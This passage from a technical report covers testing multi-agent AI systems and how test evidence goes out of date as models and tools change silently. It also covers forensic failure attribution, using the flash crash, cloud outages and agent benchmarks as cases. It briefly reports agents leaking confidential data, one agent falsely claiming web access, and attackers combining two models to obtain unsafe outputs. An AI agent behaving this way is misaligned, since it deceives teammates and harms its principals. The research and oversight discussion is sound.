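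Testing an agent alone would not reveal this habit, because it would have no other agent to believe. A tester could expose the habit by playing a colleague who makes false claims, but that is already a small test of the whole. Scoring only the team's final product can also miss failures. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that a team could deliver a correct document while one member leaked confidential information, and they recommend judging each agent separately against the interests of its own principal.

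Tests of the whole are also difficult because the same team can behave very differently from one run to the next. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026) reports that a team of coding agents exchanged an average of 31.4 messages per run in one session and 2.0 in another, with the same configuration. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026), in *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*, measured how such variation affects test scores. On 100 customer-service tasks, they compared an arrangement that shared information between attempts with one that did not, before there was anything to share, so the two were equivalent. The arrangement without sharing still scored 10 points higher in the first round, and the two were level in the second. When they compared two ways of sharing at the same point, one led by a statistically significant 18 points, but trailed by 3 when the comparison was repeated.

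Seven of ten published gains from better coordination between agents were smaller than 12 points, the upper end of the range that noise could explain in Kaliyev and Maryanskyy's experiment. They measured the noise on one model and one set of tasks, found almost none in a small trial on airline bookings, and offer the comparison as an illustration. It does not establish Richard and colleagues' conclusion that those gains are smaller than the systems' own run-to-run variation, and the gains may be real in their original settings. Testing the whole system is necessary, but a few runs provide little evidence, because detecting a true improvement of 5 points over a 50% success rate takes about 1,565 tasks for each version if the two samples are independent.

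### Whether contracts can restore composition

A software engineer might reply that one more line of code would have capped the booksellers' prices. If the first program had never charged more than $200, whatever its competitor did, the second could never have charged more than $254.12. Such a rule is a simple contract, a guarantee about a component's outputs that holds as long as its inputs meet stated assumptions. If component A's guarantees satisfy component B's assumptions and B's satisfy A's, and the reasoning isn't circular, engineers can verify the two separately and combine the results to show that the whole system has the guaranteed property.

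This works well in small systems, and Rushby wants to extend it by first blocking the ways components can interact unexpectedly. Engineers would give each component its own share of memory, processor time and communication capacity, disable functions that nobody needs, and add monitors that shut a component down when it violates an assumption. Local guarantees would then, he writes, combine "reasonably safely". However, someone needs the authority to impose these measures on every owner. A directed system of systems may have such an authority, but a virtual one does not. Some interactions also bypass the interfaces. On Concorde, debris from a burst tyre ruptured a fuel tank, and no contract between the aircraft's computers could have prevented that. Rushby says the American aviation regulator certifies only complete aircraft and engines because components can interact in unanticipated ways.

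Contracts are weaker between AI agents because form is easier to check than truth. The false report about web access, for example, could have passed any format check. *Maat* (2026) proposes fixed checks whenever one agent hands work to another, such as whether required fields are present and names match those used earlier. These checks should catch omissions and garbled messages, but the proposal does not claim to prevent every failure in the taxonomy of Cemri and colleagues. They found that standard message formats do not fix misalignment between agents.

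A deeper problem is that one agent's output determines the conditions under which the next one works. Suppose one agent reads reports that another writes, and it misreads 0.1% of clear reports and 20% of ambiguous ones. If 1% of the reports in its owner's tests are ambiguous, its error rate is about 0.3%. The writing agent's owner then releases an update, after which 30% of the reports are ambiguous. The reading agent's error rate rises to about 6%, although nobody has changed that agent. If its answers also influence the next reports, the two agents set each other's conditions, as the booksellers' programs did.

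A contract could in theory limit ambiguity, but someone would have to define it precisely enough for a machine to check. Richard and colleagues discuss contracts that an agent must satisfy only with a stated probability. If each handoff had a 99% chance of satisfying its contract and failures were independent, a chain of 20 handoffs would be free of violations about 82% of the time. The failures may not be independent, since agents built on the same model can fail together for the same reason. The review also cites a 2024 experiment in which two models each complied with less than 3% of harmful requests when attacked alone, but an attacker who combined them obtained unsafe results 43% of the time. The review's list of remedies includes a rule that the whole team must be reassessed whenever its membership changes, even if the new agent has passed every test of its own.

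## How test evidence goes out of date in service

Reassessing a team whenever its membership changes guards against only one of the ways a test result can lose its value. Richard and colleagues use the term "evidence currency" for whether a result is still informative about the system as it is now. In a system of systems, results can go out of date for five reasons, and a configuration record covers only two of them.

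### Five sources of change

The most familiar source is an update to a constituent. GitHub, which hosts software projects, publishes a tool server, a program that lets AI agents work with those projects. According to *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026), an agent can ask this server to create a repository (a store for code) by giving only a name. The same request creates a public repository in version 1.3 and a private one in version 1.4. If a company tests its agent with version 1.4 and the server's operator later goes back to 1.3 because of an unrelated fault, the next repository the agent creates this way will be public, even though the agent itself has not changed.

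Test evidence also goes out of date when constituents join or leave. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) followed remote tool servers for 12 weeks, during which the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%. If a team of agents relied on five servers that all worked in the first week, and servers failed independently and stayed down, the chance that all five still worked at the end would be about 19%. In one of Richard and colleagues' scenarios, a country connects its own system to a coalition network and brings its own rules of engagement and chain of authorisation, which makes the tested list of members out of date.

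The surroundings or the adversary can change while every constituent stays the same. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook gives the example of a surveillance aircraft that navigates by GPS and later has to fly in a war where GPS is unavailable. Operators can also change how they use a system. Engineers designed the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb, for fixed targets such as buildings, but crews worked out how to hit moving vehicles with it. In both cases the old results remain correct for the old conditions, and only the mix of conditions has changed. Testers who kept separate results for each condition can therefore recalculate the average failure rate without new tests, if they tested the condition that has become common.

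Finally, a system can change through accumulated memory or learning without anyone declaring a change. The guidebook gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and then learns to avoid brown surfaces, which may include good ground. *The Test and Evaluation of Intelligent Autonomous Systems (IAS)* (2019), by Figueiredo, Cook and Biggs of the British defence company QinetiQ, warns that such a system may learn during the test. Repeating the test may then give a different result, so the evidence can be out of date before anyone has written it up.

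### How long a configuration lasts

Updates alone can overtake a test campaign. Suppose a network has 12 constituents, and each owner updates its system every 90 days on average, independently of the others. That makes 12 × 365/90 ≈ 49 updates a year, or one every seven and a half days. If they arrive at random, the chance of a quiet period of t days is

P(no update in t days) = e^(−12t/90)

The chance of no updates in 30 days is e⁻⁴, or about 2%. In a six-week test campaign, five or six updates are likely, and the chance of none is about 0.4%. The testers will almost certainly finish with a different configuration from the one they started with, and their results will cover a series of configurations that each lasted about a week.

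Results about smaller groups of constituents last longer:

| What the result is about | Average time until an update | Chance of no update in six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| One constituent | 90 days | 63% |
| A pair of constituents | 45 days | 39% |
| All twelve | 7.5 days | 0.4% |

Evidence about the whole, which tests of the parts cannot replace, therefore goes out of date fastest.

The calculation depends on the owners acting independently. Only a strong central manager could order them all to release their updates on the same day every 90 days. There would then be only about four configurations a year, and a six-week campaign could finish almost seven weeks before the next release.

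Many updates are harmless. If only one in ten affected the behaviour under test, a six-week campaign would have a 57% chance of avoiding every update that did. But someone has to find out which updates matter, and repeating the old tests is not always enough. *SchemaCaps* (2026) examined updates to tool servers that leave every old request valid but let an agent do more than before. It found its main examples in 20 of 228 pairs of successive releases, all from six servers. Tests made up of old requests would still pass after such an update because they include none of the newly allowed requests. The study was a pilot and does not estimate how common these updates are.

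There is better evidence on how often tool servers change in some way. Many AI agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common interface with a public registry of servers. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had published more than one. About 51% had changed their description, software packages or network address. In 41% of cases, at least one change was silent: the identifiers stayed the same while the description or destination changed. About 4% had moved to a different host under the same name. Among the servers that changed, the median time to the first change was less than a day.

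These figures probably overstate the problem in one respect, because many of the silent changes were rewritten descriptions and most of the servers are obscure. But they also understate it, because the registry does not record the tools' definitions, so Kraishan could not count changes in what the tools do.

### Changes that no configuration record shows

Configuration control prompts new tests when a system's recorded configuration changes, but it misses changes in what the system has accumulated in memory. Richard and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined AI agent that maintains a picture of the sea around a naval task group and decides which sensors to consult. When one officer relieves another, the agent carries the picture over to the next watch, including its own inferences, without marking which entries are observations. Suppose it infers during the first watch that a slow vessel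 is a fishing boat. On the next watch this looks like an established fact, so the agent does not point a sensor at the vessel. The model, the software and the list of sensors are the same as in the test, so nothing prompts a new one.

If the owner added the memory to the configuration record, the configuration would change with every observation, and each change would require new tests.

The watch-keeping agent is hypothetical, but there is experimental evidence that memory alone can change behaviour. A 2026 experiment cited by Richard and colleagues varied what agents had in memory while keeping their tools and surroundings the same. The experimenters could attribute differences in behaviour to memory by comparing these agents with others that had none. There is much less evidence from agents in service. *Agent Drift* (2026) puts the typical onset of declining behaviour at 73 interactions,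 but this figure is from simulated workflows.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) measured undeclared changes more directly in the hosted language models on which many agents run. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, they monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve particular models, for more than four months. Every hour they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities that the model gave to possible first words or word fragments of its reply. They counted a change when these probabilities moved far outside their usual range.

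They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. The rate ranged from zero at OpenAI to 2.2 at Fireworks. Two providers refused to discuss the suspected changes, though one of them, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. If each of the 12 constituents relied on a different endpoint that changed at the average rate, there would be about ten such changes a year on top of the declared updates. The method cannot show whether a change made the answers better or worse.

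Studies that measure behaviour itself are smaller. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes one in which researchers tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. This is not very surprising, because the provider can serve newer versions under the same name.

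Even a model version with a fixed date may change in service. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) measured the influence of the GPT-4o version dated 6 August 2024, acting as an evaluator, on agents that adapt themselves. The measure averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The researchers infer that the model was updated without notice. The zeros could also come from a fault in the test software, although the researchers did check that the procedure and the endpoint were the same. Chauvin and colleagues had tracked the same dated version from June to December 2025 without detecting any change. If the model was updated in 2026, those six months of stable results did not reliably predict its behaviour in the next six.

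A provider can also change how it runs a model without changing the model itself. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared the answers that one fixed version of a model gave to moral questions in June and August through the same channel. One component of its bias had halved and another was unchanged, so a single overall score might have missed the difference. In June the model reasoned before answering in 59% of trials. When the researchers later tried to recover the June behaviour, it reasoned in every trial.

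One changed answer is weak evidence that a model has changed, since a model's output varies from run to run. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that a model's code for a database function passed every test one day and failed a safety-related test the next. The provider could have changed the model without announcing it, but ordinary variation could also explain the failure.

### What freezing costs and what it cannot hold still

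One answer is to freeze the configuration until the next round of tests. This works best for a constituent that its owner fully controls. For example, an owner who runs a downloadable model on its own machines can stop both the model and the software around it from changing. Of the 37 changes that Chauvin and colleagues suspected, 34 affected models with public weights, which users could in principle have run themselves.

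Freezing also delays repairs. If updates are allowed only every 90 days, a flaw discovered at a random time waits 45 days on average for its repair, and attackers can exploit it in the meantime. *Test and Evaluation Framework for Multi-Agent Systems of Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (Lanus, Hernandez and colleagues, 2021) uses a network of satellites as its example and notes that the network's intrusion-detection software may need updates to recognise new attacks. Freezing that software would preserve the test results but make the satellites easier to attack.

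A frozen constituent may also stop working with neighbours that keep changing. *MCPEvol-Bench* attributes much of the decline in working servers to compatibility conflicts that arose as the servers evolved. Some systems are useful because they change. If the owner froze the watch-keeping agent's memory, the relieving officer would no longer receive an up-to-date picture. The Department of Defense warns that a system that cannot learn may be at a disadvantage against an enemy because its responses are predictable.

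Even if one owner freezes its system completely, the weather, the enemy, the operators and everyone else's systems can still change. Hardware also wears out, which is partly why Lanus and colleagues want periodic tests of the satellites. Freezing is still useful during a test campaign because it lets testers attribute a result to a known configuration, but it does much less to keep that result current over the following year.

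### Limiting change and dating the evidence

Code isolation lets an owner change some software without repeating every test. The Department of Defense recommends separating safety-critical software, such as flight control, from the rest. Testers then examine changes to the critical part thoroughly and other changes more lightly. If four updates in five affected only noncritical software, the network of 12 would have about ten critical updates a year instead of 49, and a six-week campaign would have a 33% chance of avoiding them. Isolation costs more at the start and requires a modular design. It also has to cover communications. In the earlier example, the fault that makes an aircraft flood a shared channel with replies could lie in software that its owner considers noncritical, and the battery would still lose its track.

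QinetiQ's engineers tried using a fixed set of rules to constrain software that changes. Their system, COMPACT, decides which techniques and limits apply according to the class of airspace, the rules of engagement and the phase of the mission. The same inputs always produce the same decision, so testers can verify the rules. The algorithms that work within those rules might then need less rigorous testing. Figueiredo and colleagues described COMPACT in 2019 as an unfinished research product and said it would not be enough on its own.

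Partitioned adaptation applies a similar idea to agents with memory. The owner freezes the parts that choose and carry out actions, and lets the memory change. The benefit is limited. If an agent's action is a = f(x, m), where x is what it observes and m is what it remembers, then a can still change with m when f is frozen. The watch-keeping agent could follow the same rule it followed in the test and still ignore the vessel because of what it remembers.

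Richard and colleagues also discuss a frozen twin, a copy of the agent kept in its tested state. The agent's owner periodically gives the twin a sample of the inputs the agent has received in service and compares their responses. A difference shows the effect of accumulated memory, but someone must still judge whether the agent has learned something true or gone wrong.

A further possibility is to accept that results go out of date and to state when they do. Suppose a test has shown that a radar and a missile battery never lose a track between them. The report could attach these expiry conditions:

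| Source of change | The result expires when |
|---|---|
| Updates to constituents | The radar or the battery receives a new version |
| Constituents joining or leaving | Another system starts using their shared channel |
| Surroundings or adversary | Jamming or traffic exceeds the level in the test |
| Operators' use | Crews adopt a procedure that the test did not include |
| Memory or learning | A fixed number of days or engagements has passed |

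Memory and learning can change a system without any distinct event to trigger a retest, so test evidence for systems that have them needs a time limit. Each condition that makes evidence out of date also needs an owner who will notice when it applies and has the authority to act.

*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a strict rule of this kind for AI agents. When a provider releases a new model version, the owner suspends the agent, discards the record of normal behaviour used to monitor it, and returns it to service only after it passes new tests. The rule allows no exceptions for the two highest risk classes. In a system of systems, if each of the 49 updates a year led to a week's suspension, all 12 constituents would be available together only about 39% of the time. The rule would also miss the silent changes that Chauvin and colleagues looked for, because they happen without an announced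 release.

Richard and colleagues mention two milder alternatives, which are to screen each update to decide which test results it affects, or to approve a limited range of changes in advance, as the American regulator allows for medical devices.

If changes occur at random at a known rate λ, testers can calculate when a test result should expire. If they accept a 10% chance that a change has happened since the test, the limit is T = −ln(0.9)/λ. This is about 45 days for one hosted model with 0.86 undeclared changes a year, and less than four days for 12 such models. Nobody has a comparable rate for accumulated memory, and Richard and colleagues regard how much behavioural change should trigger new tests as an unsolved problem.

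## What forensic analysis shows and what it misses

Forensic analysis reconstructs an event from logs, wreckage, code and testimony to establish what happened and why. An owner who cannot keep test evidence current might hope to rely on it instead of testing the system of systems in operation, with engineers investigating each failure and repairing what they find. It begins after the event, whereas monitoring lets people or programs watch events as they happen and perhaps intervene. Unlike a tester, who chooses the conditions in advance, an investigator has to accept those in which the failure occurred.

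### How an investigation proceeds

Suppose that a missile battery in the air-defence network fires at a friendly aircraft. The investigators begin by preserving records, because many systems overwrite their logs within days and an owner may replace the software version involved. Next they align the clocks. The battery's log puts the launch at 7.0 seconds past the minute, and the radar's log puts its identification of the aircraft as friendly at 7.2 seconds, apparently too late. To check this, the investigators look for an exchange of messages that both systems logged. The battery sent a message at time a on its own clock, the radar received it at b and replied at c on the radar's clock, and the battery received the reply at d. If messages take equally long in both directions, the radar's clock is ahead by

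((b − a) + (c − d)) / 2

With a = 0, b = 0.45, c = 0.46 and d = 0.11, the radar's clock is 0.40 seconds ahead of the battery's. The two messages spent a total of 0.10 seconds in transit, so this estimate is off by at most 0.05 seconds, even if one message took longer than the other. The radar therefore identified the aircraft at about 6.8 seconds on the battery's clock, before the launch, and the investigators have to find out why the battery fired anyway.

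They then merge the logs into one timeline and form competing hypotheses. If the link was congested, other messages sent at that moment should also have arrived late, but if the battery's software discarded the identification, those messages should have arrived on time. Finally, the investigators recommend changes, though in a system of systems each system's owner usually decides whether to make them.

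### What the record leaves out

An investigation follows only one of the paths that events could have taken. For example, a late message might lead to a shooting only when the aircraft also appears suddenly from behind a ridge. The record of the shooting would contain both conditions, but it could not show how often they coincide or which other combinations would be just as dangerous. Failures alone also do not show whether an oddity matters. Late messages in 80% of mistaken engagements would be weak evidence that lateness matters if 75% of correct engagements had them too. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) give a real example in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*. Cemri and colleagues listed inadequate checking among the ways that teams of AI agents fail, but it was also frequent in successful runs.

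Investigators also depend on what somebody chose to record. For example, an investigator who read the memory of Richard and colleagues' watch-keeping agent could not tell which entries came from a sensor and which the agent had inferred. Asking the agent might not help. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes experiments on patients whose brain hemispheres no longer shared information, in which the left hemisphere confidently gave false explanations of what the right one had done. Williams and Yampolskiy recommend similar scepticism towards plausible explanations from AI.

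Investigators can respond to a failure only after someone notices it. An ordinary program often stops with an error message, but an AI agent can fail silently, and *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) warns that the effects of a bad decision may become visible only many steps later. Analysts can also study apparent successes. At one company described in *Challenges in Detecting Emergent Behavior in System Testing* (2021), experts who read through test data found emergent behaviour that the acceptance criteria had missed. However, the experts' time limited how much of this analysis they could do, and the company did it only in certain phases of a project.

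Forensic analysis is also harder when the systems have different owners. If three owners keep their logs for 90, 30 and 7 days, a complete joint record exists for only 7 days. Some owners may also decline to help, as two model providers did when Chauvin and colleagues asked about suspected changes.

Better record-keeping would ease most of these problems, but it would not establish causes, because a causal claim concerns what would have happened otherwise and a log records only what did happen. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) formalizes such claims for teams of AI agents. An agent's mistake at a given step of a failed run is decisive if the run would have succeeded had that mistake been corrected, with everything before it unchanged and the later steps following from the correction. When a run has several decisive mistakes, the earliest counts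 as the cause.

### A market crash with detailed records

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, fell nearly 1,000 points, mostly within minutes, and then regained much of the loss. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) put the temporary loss of market value at $1 trillion. The exchanges and trading firms involved had separate owners, and their programs reacted to one another's prices.

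The records were unusually good because exchanges log orders and trades electronically, but combining them still took months. About 250 firms had traded the main futures contract during the critical hour, according to FOW's trade press report *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*. The CFTC, which regulates futures, and the SEC, which regulates shares, investigated together. Their *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) noted that data collection across trading venues was neither standardised nor fully automated.

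The CFTC and SEC published the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), on 30 September. At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May, in an already nervous market, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Minis, futures contracts that track the S&P 500 share index. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* valued them at about $4.1 billion. The program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Fast traders bought many of the contracts and soon resold them, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. Buyers became scarce in the futures market and then in individual shares.

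*Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), a blog post published the next day, described this as positive feedback. To see when such a loop would sustain itself, suppose that one extra contract sold by the program leads to m extra trades within the minute, as traders pass it on. The program then sells 0.09 × m more contracts in the next minute. Its selling grows by this route only if 0.09 × m is greater than 1, so the contract would have to change hands more than 11 times in that minute. Contracts did circulate quickly. The CFTC and SEC found that in one 14-second period, fast traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings. But E-Mini contracts are interchangeable, so no record shows how many of those trades the fund's selling had caused.

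The fund had sold a similar amount in one day within the previous year, and no crash followed. That sale took more than five hours and used methods that took account of price and time. This supports the official account, though the market was also calmer that day.

Academic researchers used much of the same data but emphasised other causes. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2011), in *The Microstructure of the "Flash Crash"*, argued that trading had become increasingly one-sided and risky for market-makers well before the crash. Andersen and Bondarenko (2014), in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, replied that the measure behind this argument peaked after the crash. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, found that the fastest traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in a paper with the same main title, stressed that the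 trading that normally keeps prices aligned across markets had broken down.

In 2015, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. He pleaded guilty in 2016. The authorities argued that his large fake sell orders had contributed to the market imbalance during the 2010 flash crash. His orders had been in the exchange's records since 2010, but the official account of the crash did not mention him. His contribution is hard to measure because he switched his program off a few minutes before prices reached their lowest point and had used similar tactics on other days without a crash.

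These explanations can all be partly true, since a fragile market may have needed several pushes. Ranking them would require knowing how the afternoon would have gone without the fund, without Sarao, or with calmer traders. The closest thing to an experiment was the futures exchange's automatic five-second pause in E-Mini trading at 2:45:28, after which prices soon began to recover. The pause may have broken the loop, whatever had started it. The SEC approved automatic pauses for individual shares in June, more than three months before the final report, without waiting for the cause to be settled.

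### Triggers and loops in cloud computing

Large cloud services can fail through a similar loop. In a metastable failure, a temporary trigger overloads a system, and the overload then sustains itself after the trigger has gone. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) examines 22 of these failures at 11 organisations, 21 from public incident reports and one from inside Twitter. At least four of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services in the preceding decade were metastable.

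Suppose a service can handle 300 requests a second and normally receives 200. If a request gets no answer in time, the client software sends it again, up to twice. A faulty update then halves the service's capacity to 150. Requests time out and clients repeat them, so the load rises towards 3 × 200 = 600 a second. When engineers withdraw the update, capacity returns to 300, but the load is still about 600. Requests keep timing out, clients keep repeating them, and the outage continues.

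Huang and colleagues derive a limit below which this cannot happen. If retries and similar effects can multiply the load by at most w_L and divide the capacity by at most w_C, the service always recovers once the trigger has gone, provided that its normal load is below

C_stable = C_normal / (w_L × w_C)

In the example, retries multiply the load by at most three and nothing else reduces capacity, so the limit is 300 / 3 = 100 requests a second. Operators often run above such limits because spare capacity is expensive.

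An incident report on this outage could give an accurate timeline and blame the update. But the next outage might begin with a power cut or a burst of visitors, and a better update process would not prevent it. In the cases Huang and colleagues studied, retries sustained more than half of the failures, while triggers ranged from software faults and configuration changes to surges in load. Engineers usually tried to fix the trigger first, and the researchers think this was probably because they took it for the root cause. To recover, they often had to reduce the load as well.

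Some public reports contain little detail about the loop. Huang and colleagues identified a surge in load as the trigger for a 2021 failure in Wikipedia's media uploads, but they could describe the sustaining effect only as something unspecified that made a queue grow. They had more detail about the failure at Twitter, which happened during a load test on a busy day. Longer queues filled the computers' memory, so the software spent more time clearing it, which slowed the work and lengthened the queues further. Even after the test ended, the service did not fully recover until engineers restarted it.

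Forensic analysis did help identify these loops. In *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) first described the general pattern by looking back at failures they had seen over years of operating such systems. They said these failures were much easier to explain in hindsight than to predict. Comparing many incidents revealed a mechanism that engineers could easily overlook in any one of them.

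### Finding the fault in a team of AI agents

With teams of AI agents, researchers can measure how well forensic analysis works by collecting many failures and comparing automated diagnoses with experts' judgements. Zhang and colleagues assembled 184 failures from 127 systems in a benchmark called Who&When. Three experts spent 84 hours identifying the responsible agent and the decisive step in each failure, and were initially unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers.

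The best automated method for finding the agent at fault was right in 53.5% of cases, compared with about 21% for random guessing. A different method was best at finding the step where the agent went wrong, but it was right in only 14.2% of cases, compared with about 12% for random guessing. Both random-guessing figures are averages over the two kinds of system in the benchmark. The methods were therefore some help in identifying the agent but almost none in identifying the step.

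Part of the problem was that the Who&When logs contain what the agents wrote but leave out the instructions and messages they received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that in at least 21% of the cases no developer could reliably find the cause from such logs. They collected 220 new failures with full records and removed information to measure the effect. With outputs alone, their method found the right agent in 54% of cases and the right step in 17%. With the full record, the figures were 66% and 30%. Letting the method re-run parts of the failed task raised its accuracy on steps to 33%.

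Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRx*, obtained better results by adding explicit checks. Their system derives rules from the descriptions of the agents' tools, any written policies and the run itself, tests each step against them, and passes the violations to a language model that acts as judge. In one case, for example, a rule recounted the shirts in a shop's data and compared the total with the number the agent had reported. On 170 failed runs, the share of correctly identified steps varied greatly with the kind of task:

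| Kind of task | Median length in steps | Judge alone | Best result with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud incident response | 3 | 80% | 83% |
| Mixed tasks from earlier collections | 10 | 52% | 62% |
| Web and file tasks | 33 | 33% | 36% |
| Retail customer service | 36 | 30% | 43% |

The highest figure comes from very short runs, in which the judge alone did almost as well. The checks can also draw attention to a late symptom. In one run, the coordinating agent planned as if it had downloaded a document when it had not. AgentRx attributed the failure to a safety filter that blocked the team much later.

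Even the experts' answers are open to dispute. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) re-examined 88 of the Who&When failures and found that in 37 the fault entered before the step the experts had marked as decisive. It also found that in 45% of the failures from the benchmark's hand-built system, the model provider's content filter crashed the run and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The benchmark cannot represent this, because every label attributes the failure to an agent.

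High scores can be misleading too. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that a program that always blames the last step would be right 88% and 96% of the time on two sets of customer-service runs. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) describes runs where researchers had inserted an error. The agent's written reasoning stopped at that point, so picking the last step with any reasoning found the error 99.7% of the time.

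*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) scores a diagnosis by replaying the failed run, without expert labels. A model reads the log of a failed run in a simulated retail office and proposes one replacement action. Five times, the test software restores the office to its state before that step, makes the replacement, and lets the original agent continue. It does the same five times with the original action as a placebo, because some runs would succeed on a second try anyway. If the agent succeeds in four of five runs after the replacement and one of five after the placebo, the diagnosis scores 80 − 20 = 60 points.

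The best of 13 recent models averaged 51.3 points over 62 failures, although its lead was not statistically reliable. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model. These results are much more encouraging than those from Who&When, but any effective repair earns points, even if it doesn't correct the original mistake. The office also has a single owner and a state that software can restore exactly.

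Canale and Soulis also had five models monitor runs in progress and intervene at most once. One of the best models at diagnosing failures afterwards was the worst at preventing them. Diagnosis started from a run known to have failed, whereas monitoring required detecting whether anything was wrong. An owner should therefore test a model separately as a monitor, even if it diagnoses past failures well.

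### What investigators find that testers did not imagine

Aviation shows why it is worth continuing to investigate failures. The inquiry into the Comet, the first jet airliner, found both a weakness in the aircraft and a mistake in the test that should have revealed it. Two Comets broke up in flight within three months in 1954. Investigators recovered much of one from the seabed and put the fuselage of a third Comet in a water tank, where they repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure to simulate flights. It burst after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, including those it had actually made. The manufacturer's test section had survived more than 16,000 pressure cycles because earlier tests at higher pressure had strengthened the metal.

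Investigators can also discover conflicts between constituents. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people. A collision-warning device had told one crew to climb while the air traffic controller told them to descend. They obeyed the controller and descended, but the device in the other aircraft told its crew to descend too. International rules now state clearly that pilots should follow the device. A test of the warning devices in which every crew obeyed them would have missed this conflict.

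Flying has become far safer over the decades in which investigators accumulated such lessons. *Airline safety* (Barnett and Reig Torra, 2024) estimates that one passenger died per 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 and one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Not all of this improvement is due to investigations, because better engines, training and instruments also contributed.

Some of aviation's advantages do not carry over to systems of systems. Airlines fly many copies of the same aircraft, regulators can require repairs to all of them, and the law requires airliners to carry recorders. A system of systems may never return to the configuration that failed. The final report on the flash crash came 147 days after the event. The network of 12 constituents would receive about 20 updates in that time. Findings about a particular version might be obsolete by then, though findings about retries or conflicting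 instructions could remain useful for years.

Williams and Yampolskiy recommend looking for properties that make accidents likely instead of searching for one root cause. One such property is "practical drift", in which everyday work slowly departs from written procedure. The sociologist Scott Snook developed the idea while studying how American fighters shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994. Drift is hard to detect in a test where the crews know they are being watched and follow the manual.

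### Replaying the record

Record-and-replay lets engineers examine a past failure repeatedly. Most of what a program does follows from its code, so a recorder only has to save what could differ between runs. *Lightweight Record-and-Replay for Intermittent Tests Failures* (2019) explains how rr, a tool begun at the browser maker Mozilla, does this. rr saves the variable results that the operating system returns to the program and the order in which parallel tasks run. During replay, it supplies the same results and runs the tasks in the same order, so the program repeats its failure exactly. According to *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (2017), many developers use the tool daily on complex software such as web browsers.

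The recordings can be very large, and making them can change how the system behaves. According to *Lightweight User-Space Record And Replay* (2016), rr forces all tasks onto a single processor core, so some faults that occur in normal use do not appear during recording. Timing faults between constituents, which covering arrays also miss, could disappear in the same way.

A replay can also be wrong without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools sometimes failed at random, then restored each state and continued with a fixed script. When the tools failed 5% of the time, 9 of the 24 continuations differed from the original run, and at a 20% failure rate, 20 did. They differed because the saved states left out the random number generator's position. Copies restored from the same state all agreed with one another, so comparing them would not have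 revealed the mistake. When the researchers also restored the generator's position, all 24 continuations matched the original run.

Exact replay repeats only the path the system has already taken. To test a causal claim, an engineer has to change something and let events continue from there, at which point forensic analysis becomes testing. One change may not be enough. *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* (2026) treats a repair as a set of changes because some failures have no single decisive step.

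The recording also stops being valid once the change affects anyone else. Suppose investigators replay the two booksellers' price war with a cap on the first seller's price. The recording still contains the second seller's old prices, in the millions of dollars, but that seller's program would now have charged far less. The investigators need the second program, or a model that reacts as it would. For the air-defence network, they would need the radars, the aircraft, the crews and the enemy. They cannot restore all of these to an earlier moment, so they have to run some live and simulate the rest.

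## Live, virtual and constructive testing and when its results hold

Live, virtual and constructive (LVC) testing combines elements that are traditionally defined by whether the people and the equipment are real. In a live element, real people operate real equipment, as when a pilot flies an aircraft over a test range. In a virtual element, real people operate simulated equipment, as in a flight simulator. In a constructive element, a computer simulates both, as when a program moves an enemy squadron according to written tactics.

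The investigators could re-create the shooting at the friendly aircraft by flying a real aircraft with its identification set, seating a trained crew at a simulated missile battery, and having a computer generate the rest of the air traffic. The crew's simulated shots would endanger nobody, so the investigators could repeat the engagement with the identification arriving half a second later, or with twice as many aircraft in the sky.

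### Real software without a person

Engineers wrote these definitions for equipment that people operate, and autonomous systems fit them badly. Suppose testers connect the software that will fly a drone in service to a simulated aircraft. This test is not virtual, because no person takes part. It is not quite constructive either, because the software making the decisions is real, whereas a constructive test would simulate the decision-maker too. If the testers then load the software into an actual drone, the test fits none of the traditional categories.

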